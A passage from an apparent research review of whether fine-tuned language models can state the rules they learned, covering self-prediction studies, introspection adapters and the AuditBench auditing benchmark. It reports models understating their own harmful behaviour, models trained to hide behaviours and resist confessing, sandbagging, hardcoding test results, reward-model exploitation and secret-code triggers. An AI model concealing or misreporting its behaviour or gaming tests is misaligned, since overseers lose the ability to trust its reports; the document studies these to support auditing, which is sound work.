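Models that behaved more harmfully also tended to rate themselves as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 models. The training data described no one as harmful, and wrong trivia answers aren't examples of the abusive behavior in the harmfulness test, so the models were describing a tendency that had emerged from training.

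Their self-descriptions were less reliable after the second round of training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models. Some of it may reflect a difference in scoring, because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten answers to each prompt and the self-rating used averages. Still, an auditor who relied on the self-ratings would have thought these models safer than they were.

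*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to the relation between a policy and the answers it produces. The researchers took six beliefs about oneself from cognitive therapy, such as being incapable or being lovable, and wrote short reactions that a person with each belief might have to everyday events, such as a late bus. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. The researchers fine-tuned ten open models on the reactions for one belief at a time, then gave them a questionnaire with six possible replies to each item, one for each belief.

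Some items offered direct statements of the beliefs. On these, the models chose the belief behind their training reactions 19 to 32 percentage points more often after training, depending on the model. An even spread would have given each belief one choice in six. Training on the reactions therefore made the models more likely to choose the general statement behind them. But the models only had to choose from six prepared replies, and most of their choices across the questionnaire still went to other beliefs. They also confused similar beliefs. Training on "unlovable" raised the choice of "worthless" by 13.7 points and of "unlovable" itself by only 9.5.

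### Reporting the weights behind a choice

A model that describes itself as risk-seeking has given one of two likely answers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, wanted something that a model couldn't guess, so they used random numbers. They invented 100 agents, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos. Every condo has five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and each attribute has a weight w drawn at random between −100 and 100. With each attribute x scaled to run from 0 to 1, the agent picks the option with the higher total:

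U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Suppose Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is −80, his weight for natural light is 30, and the condos are otherwise equal. A condo with high ceilings (0.9) and medium light (0.5) scores −72 + 15 = −57. One with low ceilings (0.2) and slightly less light (0.4) scores −16 + 12 = −4, so Macbeth chooses it. A training example includes the two condos and his choice, but not his weights.

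General knowledge doesn't help a model guess such an agent's preferences. Most people like high ceilings, but Macbeth is as likely to dislike them as to like them. A guess about which of his five weights are positive would be right one time in 32, and the model has to get the signs right for 100 agents and also say how large each weight is. Guesses based on common sense would be wrong as often as right, so across all the agents they should show no correlation with the true weights.

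Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per agent. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers presented further choices and asked the models to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute instead of making a decision.

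The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations for the same models were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge can't explain the result. The reports still accounted for only 25% to 29% of the variation in the learned weights (the squared correlations). Reports this accurate often give the correct direction of a preference but misstate its strength.

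Training the models on correct reports for half of the agents raised their correlations for the other half to about 0.75. Their reports also improved for choices that the fine-tuning had never covered, where the models relied on their own preferences (from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o). The best published figure for people describing their own weights is about 0.80. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on the choices may simply have produced, as a side effect, a disposition to give matching reports. Someone who wants to learn a model's policy from its reports could use them under either explanation, provided they are accurate.

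Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on the open Qwen3 models and tracked the results during training. Models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report the weights behind its choices with any accuracy. By the end, the 4-billion and 8-billion versions' reports correlated negatively with their behavior, and the researchers can't explain why.

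With somewhat better training settings, the largest model did much better, but its reports lagged far behind its choices:

| | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per character so far | About 320 | About 960 |
| Match between choices and intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Match between reports and choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Between steps 1,000 and 3,000, the model's choices improved a little and its reports improved much more, although the training data never included a report. A developer who was satisfied with the behavior and stopped at step 1,000 would have had a model that followed its rule but couldn't state it, while continuing the same training to step 3,000 produced one that could do both. A model's failure to state its rule may therefore reflect too little training rather than a limit of learning from examples. Atkinson and colleagues saw no comparable delay in the Gemma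 4 family, however, where the 31-billion-parameter model gave accurate reports and a much smaller one did not.

### From a single number to a safety policy

These experiments give strong reason to think that the pharmacy's student could say where the policy's boundary lies if it saw enough answers on both sides. Models have stated facts that they could not have known or guessed, including the definition of x + 883 and hundreds of arbitrary weights, after training on examples that never mentioned them. A ban on giving doses for prescription medicines should be easier to state, because the student already has the concepts of a dose, a prescription and a pharmacist, and a written answer contains far more information than a choice between two condos. Stronger models also tend to do better at such tasks.

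The argument is weakest where it extends results about one number, name or trait to a document with many clauses and exceptions. None of these experiments trained a model on answers produced under such a document and then asked it to state the clauses. In 2024, *Connecting the Dots* itself judged that models were unlikely to show this ability in situations that matter for safety, because these would require much more complex reasoning.

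The main difficulty is probably that a policy's clauses have no names in the training data, not that there are many of them. GPT-3.5 learned 19 functions in one round of training, and GPT-4o learned 500 weights, but each function and each set of weights had a name that the researchers could use to ask for it. Mixture of Functions is the only one of the five tasks without names, and there the models reproduced the outputs almost perfectly but were poor at identifying the two functions behind them. A question such as "What is your rule on doses?" gives the student a topic, which may work as well as a name. If asked only "What are your rules?", the student might leave out most of them. An auditor who asks about one topic at a time has a better chance, but has to think of the topics first.

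Shenoy and colleagues asked 100 general questions of a model that had learned 52 known biases, and it acknowledged only two of them. This is weak evidence about training only on examples, because the model had also learned to conceal its biases, and its training included documents about them.

Exceptions seem harder for models to report than numbers. Under the pharmacy's rule, the student should refuse a dose if the medicine needs a prescription and give it otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained an open model, Gemma 3 12B, on a similar rule, which was to gamble if a trigger appeared in the prompt and play safe otherwise. The model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples, but when asked whether its behavior depended on such a trigger, it did worse than before the training. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results on the same task, so the failure isn't inevitable. An arbitrary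 trigger may also be harder to report than a condition with an obvious purpose, such as whether a medicine needs a prescription.

Details of the training method can also affect whether a model can state the rule. In the same study, a model with adapters on all its layers could not define 3x + 2 after the Functions training, while a model with an adapter on one early layer could. Two developers might therefore train models on identical answers and get different results when they ask for the rule.

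The errors in these experiments also tend toward familiar or similar answers. GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul instead of Ankara and x + 2 instead of x + 5, and models trained on "unlovable" preferred "worthless". The pharmacy's rule resembles the very familiar advice to consult a professional about any medicine. If the student makes the same kind of error, it will state that standard advice and omit the pharmacy's specific permission to give doses for medicines sold without a prescription. The statement would sound reasonable and be mostly true, but the omission would be a serious mistake in a policy.

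Rare clauses are another problem. If an exception applies to 1% of the pharmacy's 5,000 questions, the student sees 50 examples of it. GPT-4o could roughly report weights after 50 choices per agent, but Qwen3's reports were still poor after about 320 choices per character. A long policy could easily contain clauses that the student follows but can't yet describe.

A model might be able to state even the clauses that its examples don't cover if it recognizes the policy. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always answers in German. They then filled the prompt with German answers, presented as the model's own, and asked for its name. GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin. It didn't manage this with the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini struggled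 with all three.

Some companies publish their policies, so a model's original training data may include one. Training on compliant answers could then lead the model to reproduce clauses from that document that none of the examples illustrate. Even if accurate, those clauses would have been learned from the document. To test what the examples alone can teach, an experimenter needs a policy that was not in the model's original training data.

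## The view that models describe AI assistants in general

The models in the previous section described habits that researchers had just trained into them. People also ask chat assistants about habits that nobody set out to teach, such as how easily they give in when a user disagrees. Blandfort and Pawar argue that models answer these questions from a general picture of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants, and that the answers contain almost nothing specific to the model answering. Their September 2026 study makes the strongest case for this view because it compares each model's self-description with predictions that don't draw on that model.

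### From a question to a correlation

One of their evaluations measures sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user objects. The questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and each subject is one condition. A model answers 20 questions in a subject, and after each one the user insists that a different option is right. If the model gets 16 questions right and then abandons four of those answers, its measured rate for the subject is 25%. In a separate conversation, the researchers describe the situation and ask the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. Its reply is the predicted rate.

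They then correlate the predicted rates with the measured rates across the 23 subjects set aside for the final test. A correlation near zero means the predictions don't indicate where the model gives in more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero, as Llama-3.3-70B did by answering 0% each time. Other models' average rate of giving in, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, correlated with Llama's measured rates at 0.37.

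With only 20 questions per subject, the measured rates depend partly on luck, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the noise ceiling, the highest correlation the noise allows, by simulating repeat measurements and checking how well they agree. They drop any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71, because a low score there might only mean that the behavior was too erratic to predict.

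The ceiling also helps them estimate how much of a behavior is peculiar to one model. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the ceiling, then

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. For exam accuracy, the share was about 0.04, because models tend to find the same subjects hard. For breaking an airline's rules while acting as its booking agent, it was about 0.97. Poor self-prediction therefore means little on the exam, where there was hardly anything model-specific to know, and much more on the airline task.

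The full study has nine evaluations, which also cover demographic bias, cheating for points, misuse of tools, lying under pressure and blackmail. It compares fifteen ways of predicting behavior for twelve model entries. Six are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down their main claims before scoring the test data. Nine of their thirteen predictions held, one held partly and three failed.

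### Taking the model out of the question

The central comparison keeps the information the same and changes whom the question is about. These are the average correlations with a model's measured behavior:

| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
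| Other models, each asked about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Showing a model the test items helped considerably. The general question was about as accurate as the personal one, which asked about "you", since the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The 0.35 somewhat overstates the advantage of other models because it averages several models' answers, which removes noise. A fairer comparison uses each model's answers separately. These correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and at 0.25 with that of other models.

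Models also showed no special insight into their own behavior when given their own records. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their measured rates on some conditions and asked them to predict the rest, the predicted and measured rates correlated at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it made the same predictions from the same records. Sonnet might be better at reading tables, so the researchers also had the small models read one another's records. The small models were no better at predicting their own behavior from their own records than at predicting another model's behavior from that model's record.

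After the researchers accounted for what other models do, a model's item-by-item predictions still added a little information about its own behavior, with a correlation of 0.12. This leaves some room for self-knowledge, but a model could add that much just by interpreting the test questions well.

Another possible explanation is that the situations in the original questions addressed the model as "you", so a model asked about AI agents in general might have imagined its own response and reported that. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the situations in the third person and varied only the subject of the final question. The results for the model and for a typical assistant then differed by 0.01 or less.

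*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found a similar pattern in how agents work. The researchers observed models on 86 everyday tasks and classified their habits on 23 points, such as whether they ask the user questions before starting. For each point, 14 of the models then picked their own usual behavior from a list. Their answers matched their own most common behavior 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choice, but they matched the other models' most common behavior almost as often, at 48.7%.

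However, individual models differed widely from the average. Claude Opus 5's self-description matched its own behavior on 56.5% of the points and other models' behavior on only 31.8%. GPT-5.6 Terra's self-description also matched its own behavior clearly more often (69.6% against 51.8%), while Claude Haiku 4.5's matched other models' behavior more often than its own. With 23 points per model, Opus 5's advantage amounts to five or six answers, so it could partly be due to luck, and also to training on documents that describe Claude. Still, a purely general picture of AI assistants would not explain why Opus 5's answers fit its own behavior so much better than that of other models.

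### Flattering answers

Models answered differently when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general, mostly in their own favor. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the test items. On the exam, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher.

The bias was most extreme in an evaluation that pressures an agent to use a forbidden tool when a safe one would also work. Every model answered that it would never use the forbidden tool, so the answers didn't distinguish the models that used it from those that didn't. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning never used it in the test cases. The models that sometimes did understated their measured rates by 42 percentage points on average.

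Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model asked "would you?" tends to state a policy, namely that it wouldn't, while a model asked about assistants in general estimates a frequency. Changing only the subject of the question reduced the share of answers that were exactly zero from 72% to 49%. In this report's terms, the personal question produces a stated rule, which is often not the learned rule.

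More explicit questions could make the denials worse. In one evaluation, the model takes an exam that shows how many points each option earns, and sometimes an option the model believes is wrong earns the most. Given a brief description of the test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite estimated on average that it would choose such an option 75% of the time. When the researchers described the test in detail and named the behavior as choosing a wrong answer for points, its estimate fell to zero.

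The models might know their real tendencies and hide them. To test this, the researchers gave the smaller models lists of behaviors and asked only how many they would engage in. Comparing the answers for lists with and without the sensitive behavior gave an estimate of its rate without any model having to admit to it. These estimates did not correlate with actual behavior. Asking which of two situations was more likely to lead the model to misbehave worked better, with a correlation of 0.22, so some of the failure comes from reluctance to give an incriminating number. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

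Song and colleagues found flattering answers too, although they told the models to report typical rather than ideal behavior. All 14 models most often described themselves as openly admitting mistakes when a user pointed out a problem, but only one actually did so more often than it responded in other ways. The models also reported unflattering habits, such as presenting a result without visibly checking it, so Song and colleagues caution that their data don't establish a general bias toward desirable answers.

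### Larger models

The larger models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models' on the four evaluations where a comparison was possible. A clearer advantage would be expected if self-knowledge came with general ability. The uncertainty range is −0.12 to 0.17, so the study found no clear improvement but can't rule out a modest one. Across all twelve entries, more accurate self-reports tended to go with higher exam scores, but this correlation could be due to chance.

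Reasoning made GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro better at predicting their own behavior from the test items, but it improved their predictions about AI agents in general at least as much. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that reasoning helped these models predict how AI assistants respond to a question, not identify which tendencies were their own.

### Models trained to predict themselves

In October 2024, Binder and colleagues found evidence that models do know something about themselves that outsiders don't. Each of their questions asked about a model's answer to one particular prompt. Suppose a model would continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo". The researchers ask what the second letter of its answer would be, without letting it write out any reasoning, and count "o" as correct.

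Untrained models did poorly, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on 30,000 examples of such questions with the correct answers about its own behavior. On new kinds of prompt, each model then predicted itself better than a second model trained on the same facts about it:

| Model whose answers are predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
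| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2%. Llama's predictions also reflected how likely it was to give each of several answers, although its training had shown only the most likely one.

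Another experiment by Binder and colleagues resembles examples-only training more closely. After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behavior, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about that behavior. On other prompts where this training changed GPT-4o's answer, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, so they had partly followed a change that came from examples alone. The pharmacy's student might similarly be able to predict whether it would give an ibuprofen dose, if it had first learned to answer questions about its own behavior.

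The advantage had limits. GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than another model did. Models did no better than a simple guess at predicting the length of their response, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review they would write. That fits the researchers' suggestion that models compute their own answer internally, which would work for a word but not for a story. When Llama and GPT-4o both learned to predict whether Llama would change its answer under questioning, GPT-4o did slightly better (76.5% against 74.5%). Both studies tested whether models have special knowledge of their own sycophancy, and neither found that they do.

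### What training on a model's own record changed

Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four models, then added a test that Binder and colleagues had not used. They checked whether a model that had learned to predict its answer to one prompt could also describe how it tends to behave across many:

| Model | Accuracy on single prompts, before and after | Correlation of self-reports with behavior, before and after |
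|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The training again made models much better at predicting single answers but barely affected their descriptions of themselves. The two findings are therefore compatible. A model can have some access to what it is about to write and still lack an accurate general description of its behavior. A rule is a general description, so predicting single answers well doesn't show that a model can state one.

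The researchers also trained models directly on general facts about their own behavior. They gave a model several example questions and trained it to predict how many of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes", using the rate they had measured as the label. The models learned to predict such rates for new groups of questions, but the training also changed how often they answered "yes", so a tuned model could be describing its behavior from before the training. To test how well a model can describe its present behavior, experimenters need to measure that behavior again after training.

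Some of the apparent gains did not reflect self-knowledge. On the demographic-bias evaluation, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.41 after this training. But the correlation between other models' average behavior and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting that increase leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. The corresponding gains for the other three models were between 0.07 and 0.14, and none of these gains carried over consistently to sycophancy or exam accuracy.

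Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation, which they label as interpretation. When a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it will give, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to report that information. But while processing any single prompt, the model doesn't represent how often it gives in to users across many subjects, so fine-tuning can only teach it to associate a type of question with a number.

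GPT-4o could partly report the arbitrary preferences that Plunkett and colleagues trained into it, so this explanation doesn't seem to hold for all general tendencies. Training on consistent examples can evidently produce something more general than a memorized number. The explanation may still hold for tendencies that arise by accident, with no simple pattern behind them.

### The dispute over privileged access

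Other researchers have since tested whether models know things about themselves that an equally informed outsider wouldn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, concludes that models can have such privileged access on certain tasks, but not on all tasks, and not reliably.

Some of the evidence in favor comes from explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much an explanation of a model's behavior helps other models predict that behavior. The model's own explanations helped more than those by outside models that saw only its inputs and outputs, even when the outside models were stronger. For models that reason before answering, this advantage might come from their private notes, but Gemma 3 models, which don't reason first, had it too. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that, after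 fine-tuning, models explained their own processing better than more capable models could. One task was to explain how removing parts of the input affects the output.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same advantage in behavior that arises in ordinary use and found none. In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the program's "max" and "min" parameters "a" and "b". A model that understood its own behavior could have predicted this effect. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models to make such predictions about themselves and each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Both models are small, however, and Binder and colleagues had also found almost no advantage in their weakest model.

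*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, at which they had just written a sentence. A second model judged the same sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models' temperatures. A sentence written at a high temperature looks odd to any reader, so a model can answer correctly without access to its own internal states.

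Even an advantage over outsiders might not amount to introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states as such, as well as use them. Internal simulation of the kind Binder and colleagues propose would not meet this condition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes their result to a model's access to its own learned concepts, without explicit awareness of how it processes information.

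*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also mentions an earlier test by Laine and colleagues that is closer to the pharmacy's problem. They gave models situations where two decision rules applied equally well and asked each model which rule it would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance. A student whose examples fit both "no doses" and "no doses for prescription medicines" would face a similar question about itself.

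### What carries over to a newly trained rule

Blandfort and Pawar asked ordinary models about behavior that, for the most part, no one had deliberately trained into them. Nobody wrote a rule telling Llama to give in more often on some exam subjects than on others, and there may be no short description of where it does. The pharmacy's student, by contrast, learned from 5,000 answers that all followed a one-sentence rule. It could have learned that rule even if it couldn't describe its accidental habits. Blandfort and Pawar's explanation also doesn't cover the reports of arbitrary preferences, because a model couldn't work out from a general picture of AI assistants whether Macbeth dislikes high ceilings.

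A model's account is hardest to trust when it concerns a safety policy, because the answer a developer wants the model to learn is usually the one any assistant would give, as with the models that all denied they would use the forbidden tool. Having the policy's text doesn't solve this. In the airline evaluation, agents worked under a written policy of about 1,300 words and were asked how often they would break its rules in different kinds of cases. Their predictions correlated with their behavior at only 0.01, and at 0.11 when they saw how each case began. Those figures come from seven conditions and from long conversations that are hard to foresee, but they give no reason to think that a model can predict where it will break a policy it works under.

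A fluent, sensible statement of a safety policy is therefore weak evidence that the statement describes the rule the model follows. When the pharmacy's staff ask the student for its rule, they should also ask what AI medical assistants generally do, and give weight only to the differences between the two answers. Even those differences could be flattery, making the stated rule sound stricter than the student's behavior.

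## The view that models hold the rule but must be trained to report it

In April 2026, Shenoy and colleagues offered another explanation for poor self-reports. They think a fine-tuned model already has the information about its learned behavior and lacks only a reliable way to put it into words. Their evidence is the introspection adapter, which they train across many fine-tuned models. If they are right, the pharmacy's student might fail every question about its rule, yet be able to state it after a little more training that doesn't involve medicines.

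### One adapter for hundreds of models

The method starts from one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned up to 682 copies of it, each with its own LoRA adapter, to show particular behaviors. One copy downplays fire risks, another always chooses the cheapest home, and another adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling. Because the researchers chose the behaviors, they had a correct description of every copy, which nobody has for an ordinary model.

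They then trained the introspection adapter on all the copies together. They froze each copy's behavior adapter, attached the introspection adapter, and asked general questions, such as whether the copy had any peculiarities that might affect its answers. The target answer was a first-person description, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". Training minimizes

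L(A) = −E[ log p(y | x; M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A) ]

Here M is the base model, Δᵢ the behavior adapter of copy i, A the introspection adapter, x the question and y the correct description. The symbol ⊕ means attaching an adapter, and E is the average over copies and questions. The loss is low when every copy, with A attached, assigns high probability to the description of its own behavior.

Training changes only A, which all copies share. Many copies also get the same questions, so A can't succeed by memorizing one answer to each question. It has to turn whatever Δᵢ does inside the model into a description of that copy's behavior. The researchers tested A on copies they left out of this training.

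An adapter trained this way often invents behaviors. To reduce this, Shenoy and colleagues added a round of direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The adapter described copies with behaviors from a tenth set aside for this stage, and a second model scored each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. The preferred answer in a pair had to score at least 7, and the rejected one at least two points lower. Other pairs set the true description against one of an unrelated behavior. Remarks that fit any AI model score low, so this stage also discourages the general answers that Blandfort and Pawar describe.

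### What the copies learned from

The researchers trained most of the copies by context distillation, after a judge model had removed answers that didn't show the behavior. When they also removed explicit mentions of the behavior, the procedure was close to training on examples alone.

The pharmacy's student most resembles the 98 copies that follow a decision rule, such as the one that always picks the cheapest home. Each trained on 450 to 1,000 answers that a model had rewritten to remove the rule. The rewriting kept the rest of the reasoning, so an answer might still have discussed prices at length without stating that price decides the choice. Another group is closer to the case of a rarely used clause, because its copies trained on 10,000 conversations, only 6% to 15% of which showed the behavior.

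Shenoy and colleagues compared copies of three sizes from the Qwen3 family of open models. Without the adapter, the copies correctly described their behavior less than 10% of the time at every size. With it, the rate was 37.7% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 77.3% for the largest (14 billion).

These rates measure whether a model can name the kind of behavior it learned. The grading model is told to accept "I sandbag on math problems" from a model that deliberately underperforms on number theory, and "I have issues with response length" from one that writes too much. By that standard, the pharmacy's student might pass if it said it restricts advice about medicines, without mentioning prescriptions or pharmacists.

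Guessing could also explain some of the correct answers. The questions for the decision-rule copies describe the task, and an adapter that has seen many such rules might guess that a model choosing homes picks the cheapest. The unaided rate doesn't measure this, because the unaided copies never learned what kind of answer to give. A better baseline would be how often the adapter gives the same description when attached to the wrong copy.

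### AuditBench

The adapter's hardest published test uses models that other researchers had trained to hide their behavior. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built them for *AuditBench*, a benchmark for tools that uncover what a model has learned. It covers 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behavior, some models learned from 3,000 demonstrations mixed with ordinary conversations, and others from 40,000 documents describing the behavior. The researchers then trained all 56 models not to confess, using one of two methods for each model.

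In the standard test, an AI agent questions a model, with or without an extra tool, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the model's behavior is right. In the comparison by Shenoy and colleagues, the agent succeeded in an average of 59% of runs with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, which has the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format, so the adapter's lead may be as small as one percentage point.

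When the researchers questioned the models directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 gave a correct description at least once. This is a lenient measure, because an auditor who doesn't know the behavior must also tell the correct description from the wrong ones.

AuditBench also provides evidence that some models don't need an adapter. Before they were trained against confessing, its models often admitted their behaviors when asked. This supports the claim that the models already had the information, but counts against the claim that they must be trained to report it. On these models, the adapter may partly be undoing the training against confessing. That can't explain the results on the Qwen3 copies, which had no such training. Models trained on demonstrations also confessed less often than those trained on documents.

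### Many behaviors with one aim

A written policy usually has many clauses that serve one purpose. The closest case in the study by Shenoy and colleagues is the model with 52 biases mentioned earlier. It acknowledged only two of them unaided but named 16 with the adapter, including one that it wasn't directly trained on but had picked up by generalizing from the others. This is a considerable improvement for an adapter trained to report a single behavior per copy.

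All 52 biases exploit the errors of reward models, the models that score answers during training, and share the aim of getting a high score. The model did not mention this aim in answer to any of the 100 questions. If the same pattern held for a long policy taught by examples alone, an auditor would recover perhaps a third of the clauses and have to infer their purpose.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

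In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of training one adapter to describe many fine-tuned models. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses the same kind of loss without the preference stage. They tested it on two kinds of model. Each model of the first kind mentions a hidden topic, such as the NBA, only when the user's message starts with a code that includes three secret digits. Each model of the second kind learned to write news stories based on a single headline, which never appeared in the stories as a sentence. The adapter had to name the topic or the headline.

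These are the average scores on Qwen3-4B, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Adapter | Naming the hidden topic | Naming the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked very well on the kind of model it was trained for and hardly at all on the other. Goel and colleagues suspected that their training data lacked variety, and later results partly confirm this. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of behavior groups from one to seven, the rate of correct descriptions on held-out copies of Qwen3-14B rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. But on AuditBench, whose models are less like the training set, the rate rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% and then leveled off.

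Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, but these failed on all 100 test models for each of five base models. They suggest that to name a topic, the model only has to trigger some version of the behavior, while to name the code, it has to work backwards from a detector to what it detects. They compare this to working out a password from a program that can only check whether a password is right.

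A policy's conditions resemble the code in some ways, because the student has to detect whether a medicine needs a prescription before refusing. But the code's three random digits have no connection with the NBA, whereas there is an obvious reason to treat prescription medicines differently. Shenoy and colleagues did train their adapters on descriptions with meaningful conditions, such as a request to fix spelling. It is unclear how often the adapters get the condition right, because the grading accepts descriptions that leave out such details.

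### Revealing the rule or decoding it

Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out an ability the model already has. It could also be a decoder that learned to translate changes in a model's weights into English. The two accounts are hard to separate because of how adapters combine. In each adapted layer, the output is

h = Wx + Δᵢx + Ax

where x is the layer's input, W the base model's matrix, Δᵢ the copy's learned change and A the introspection adapter's addition. The order of the terms makes no difference. One can regard the sum as the fine-tuned copy, W + Δᵢ, with some help in describing itself. One can equally regard it as an interpreter, W + A, that receives the copy's weight change as its input. The useful question is how much of the work the copy could do before anyone trained A.

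Very small adapters provide some of the best evidence that a model could already do much of what is needed to describe its own behavior. On Qwen3-14B, an adapter of rank 1 on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Even a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations, produced 2.38 times as many correct descriptions as the unaided copies. The vector is identical for every copy and can't decode anything by itself, so each copy's existing weights must do most of the computation that turns its behavior into a description. But where the unaided rate was below 10%, as in the comparison of sizes, the vector still produced a correct description less than a quarter of the time.

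Shenoy and colleagues also examined one copy that adds warnings about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. They used a logit lens, which shows the words a middle layer would predict if it were the last. Words related to hazards appeared in the middle layers and faded before the end without the adapter, but lasted to the final layer with it. This might mean that the copy had information about its behavior but couldn't report it. However, a copy that puts safety warnings in every answer will probably represent hazards in its activations whatever the question, so the words could equally be the start of its usual behavior.

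If the adapter works by describing behavior that the question has already triggered, it would help less with a rule like the pharmacy's, because a general question about peculiarities doesn't prompt the student to refuse a dose. But the adapter named models' hidden topics even when the question didn't include their secret code, which is evidence that adapters can also describe behavior the question hasn't triggered.

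The most direct test used behavior that was already in the base model. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models, one that gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and one that cheats on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Using each as a new base model, they trained an introspection adapter on copies with other behaviors. Every copy also had the old behavior, but the answers the adapter was trained to give never mentioned it, so an adapter that only translated the copies' weight changes into words would not be expected to report it. The two models described the old behavior in 8% and 10% of their answers with the adapter attached, and in none without it.

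The rates were higher, at 22% and 26%, when the behavior was added after the adapter's training. The adapter therefore seems to work best on changes to the model it was trained on, but it sometimes works on other changes too. The 0% baseline is again weak because it comes from models without the adapter. A lenient grader might also accept a vague remark about being too positive as a description of the first behavior. It would help to know how often the same adapter gives these descriptions for models that lack the behaviors.

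### What outside readers can recover

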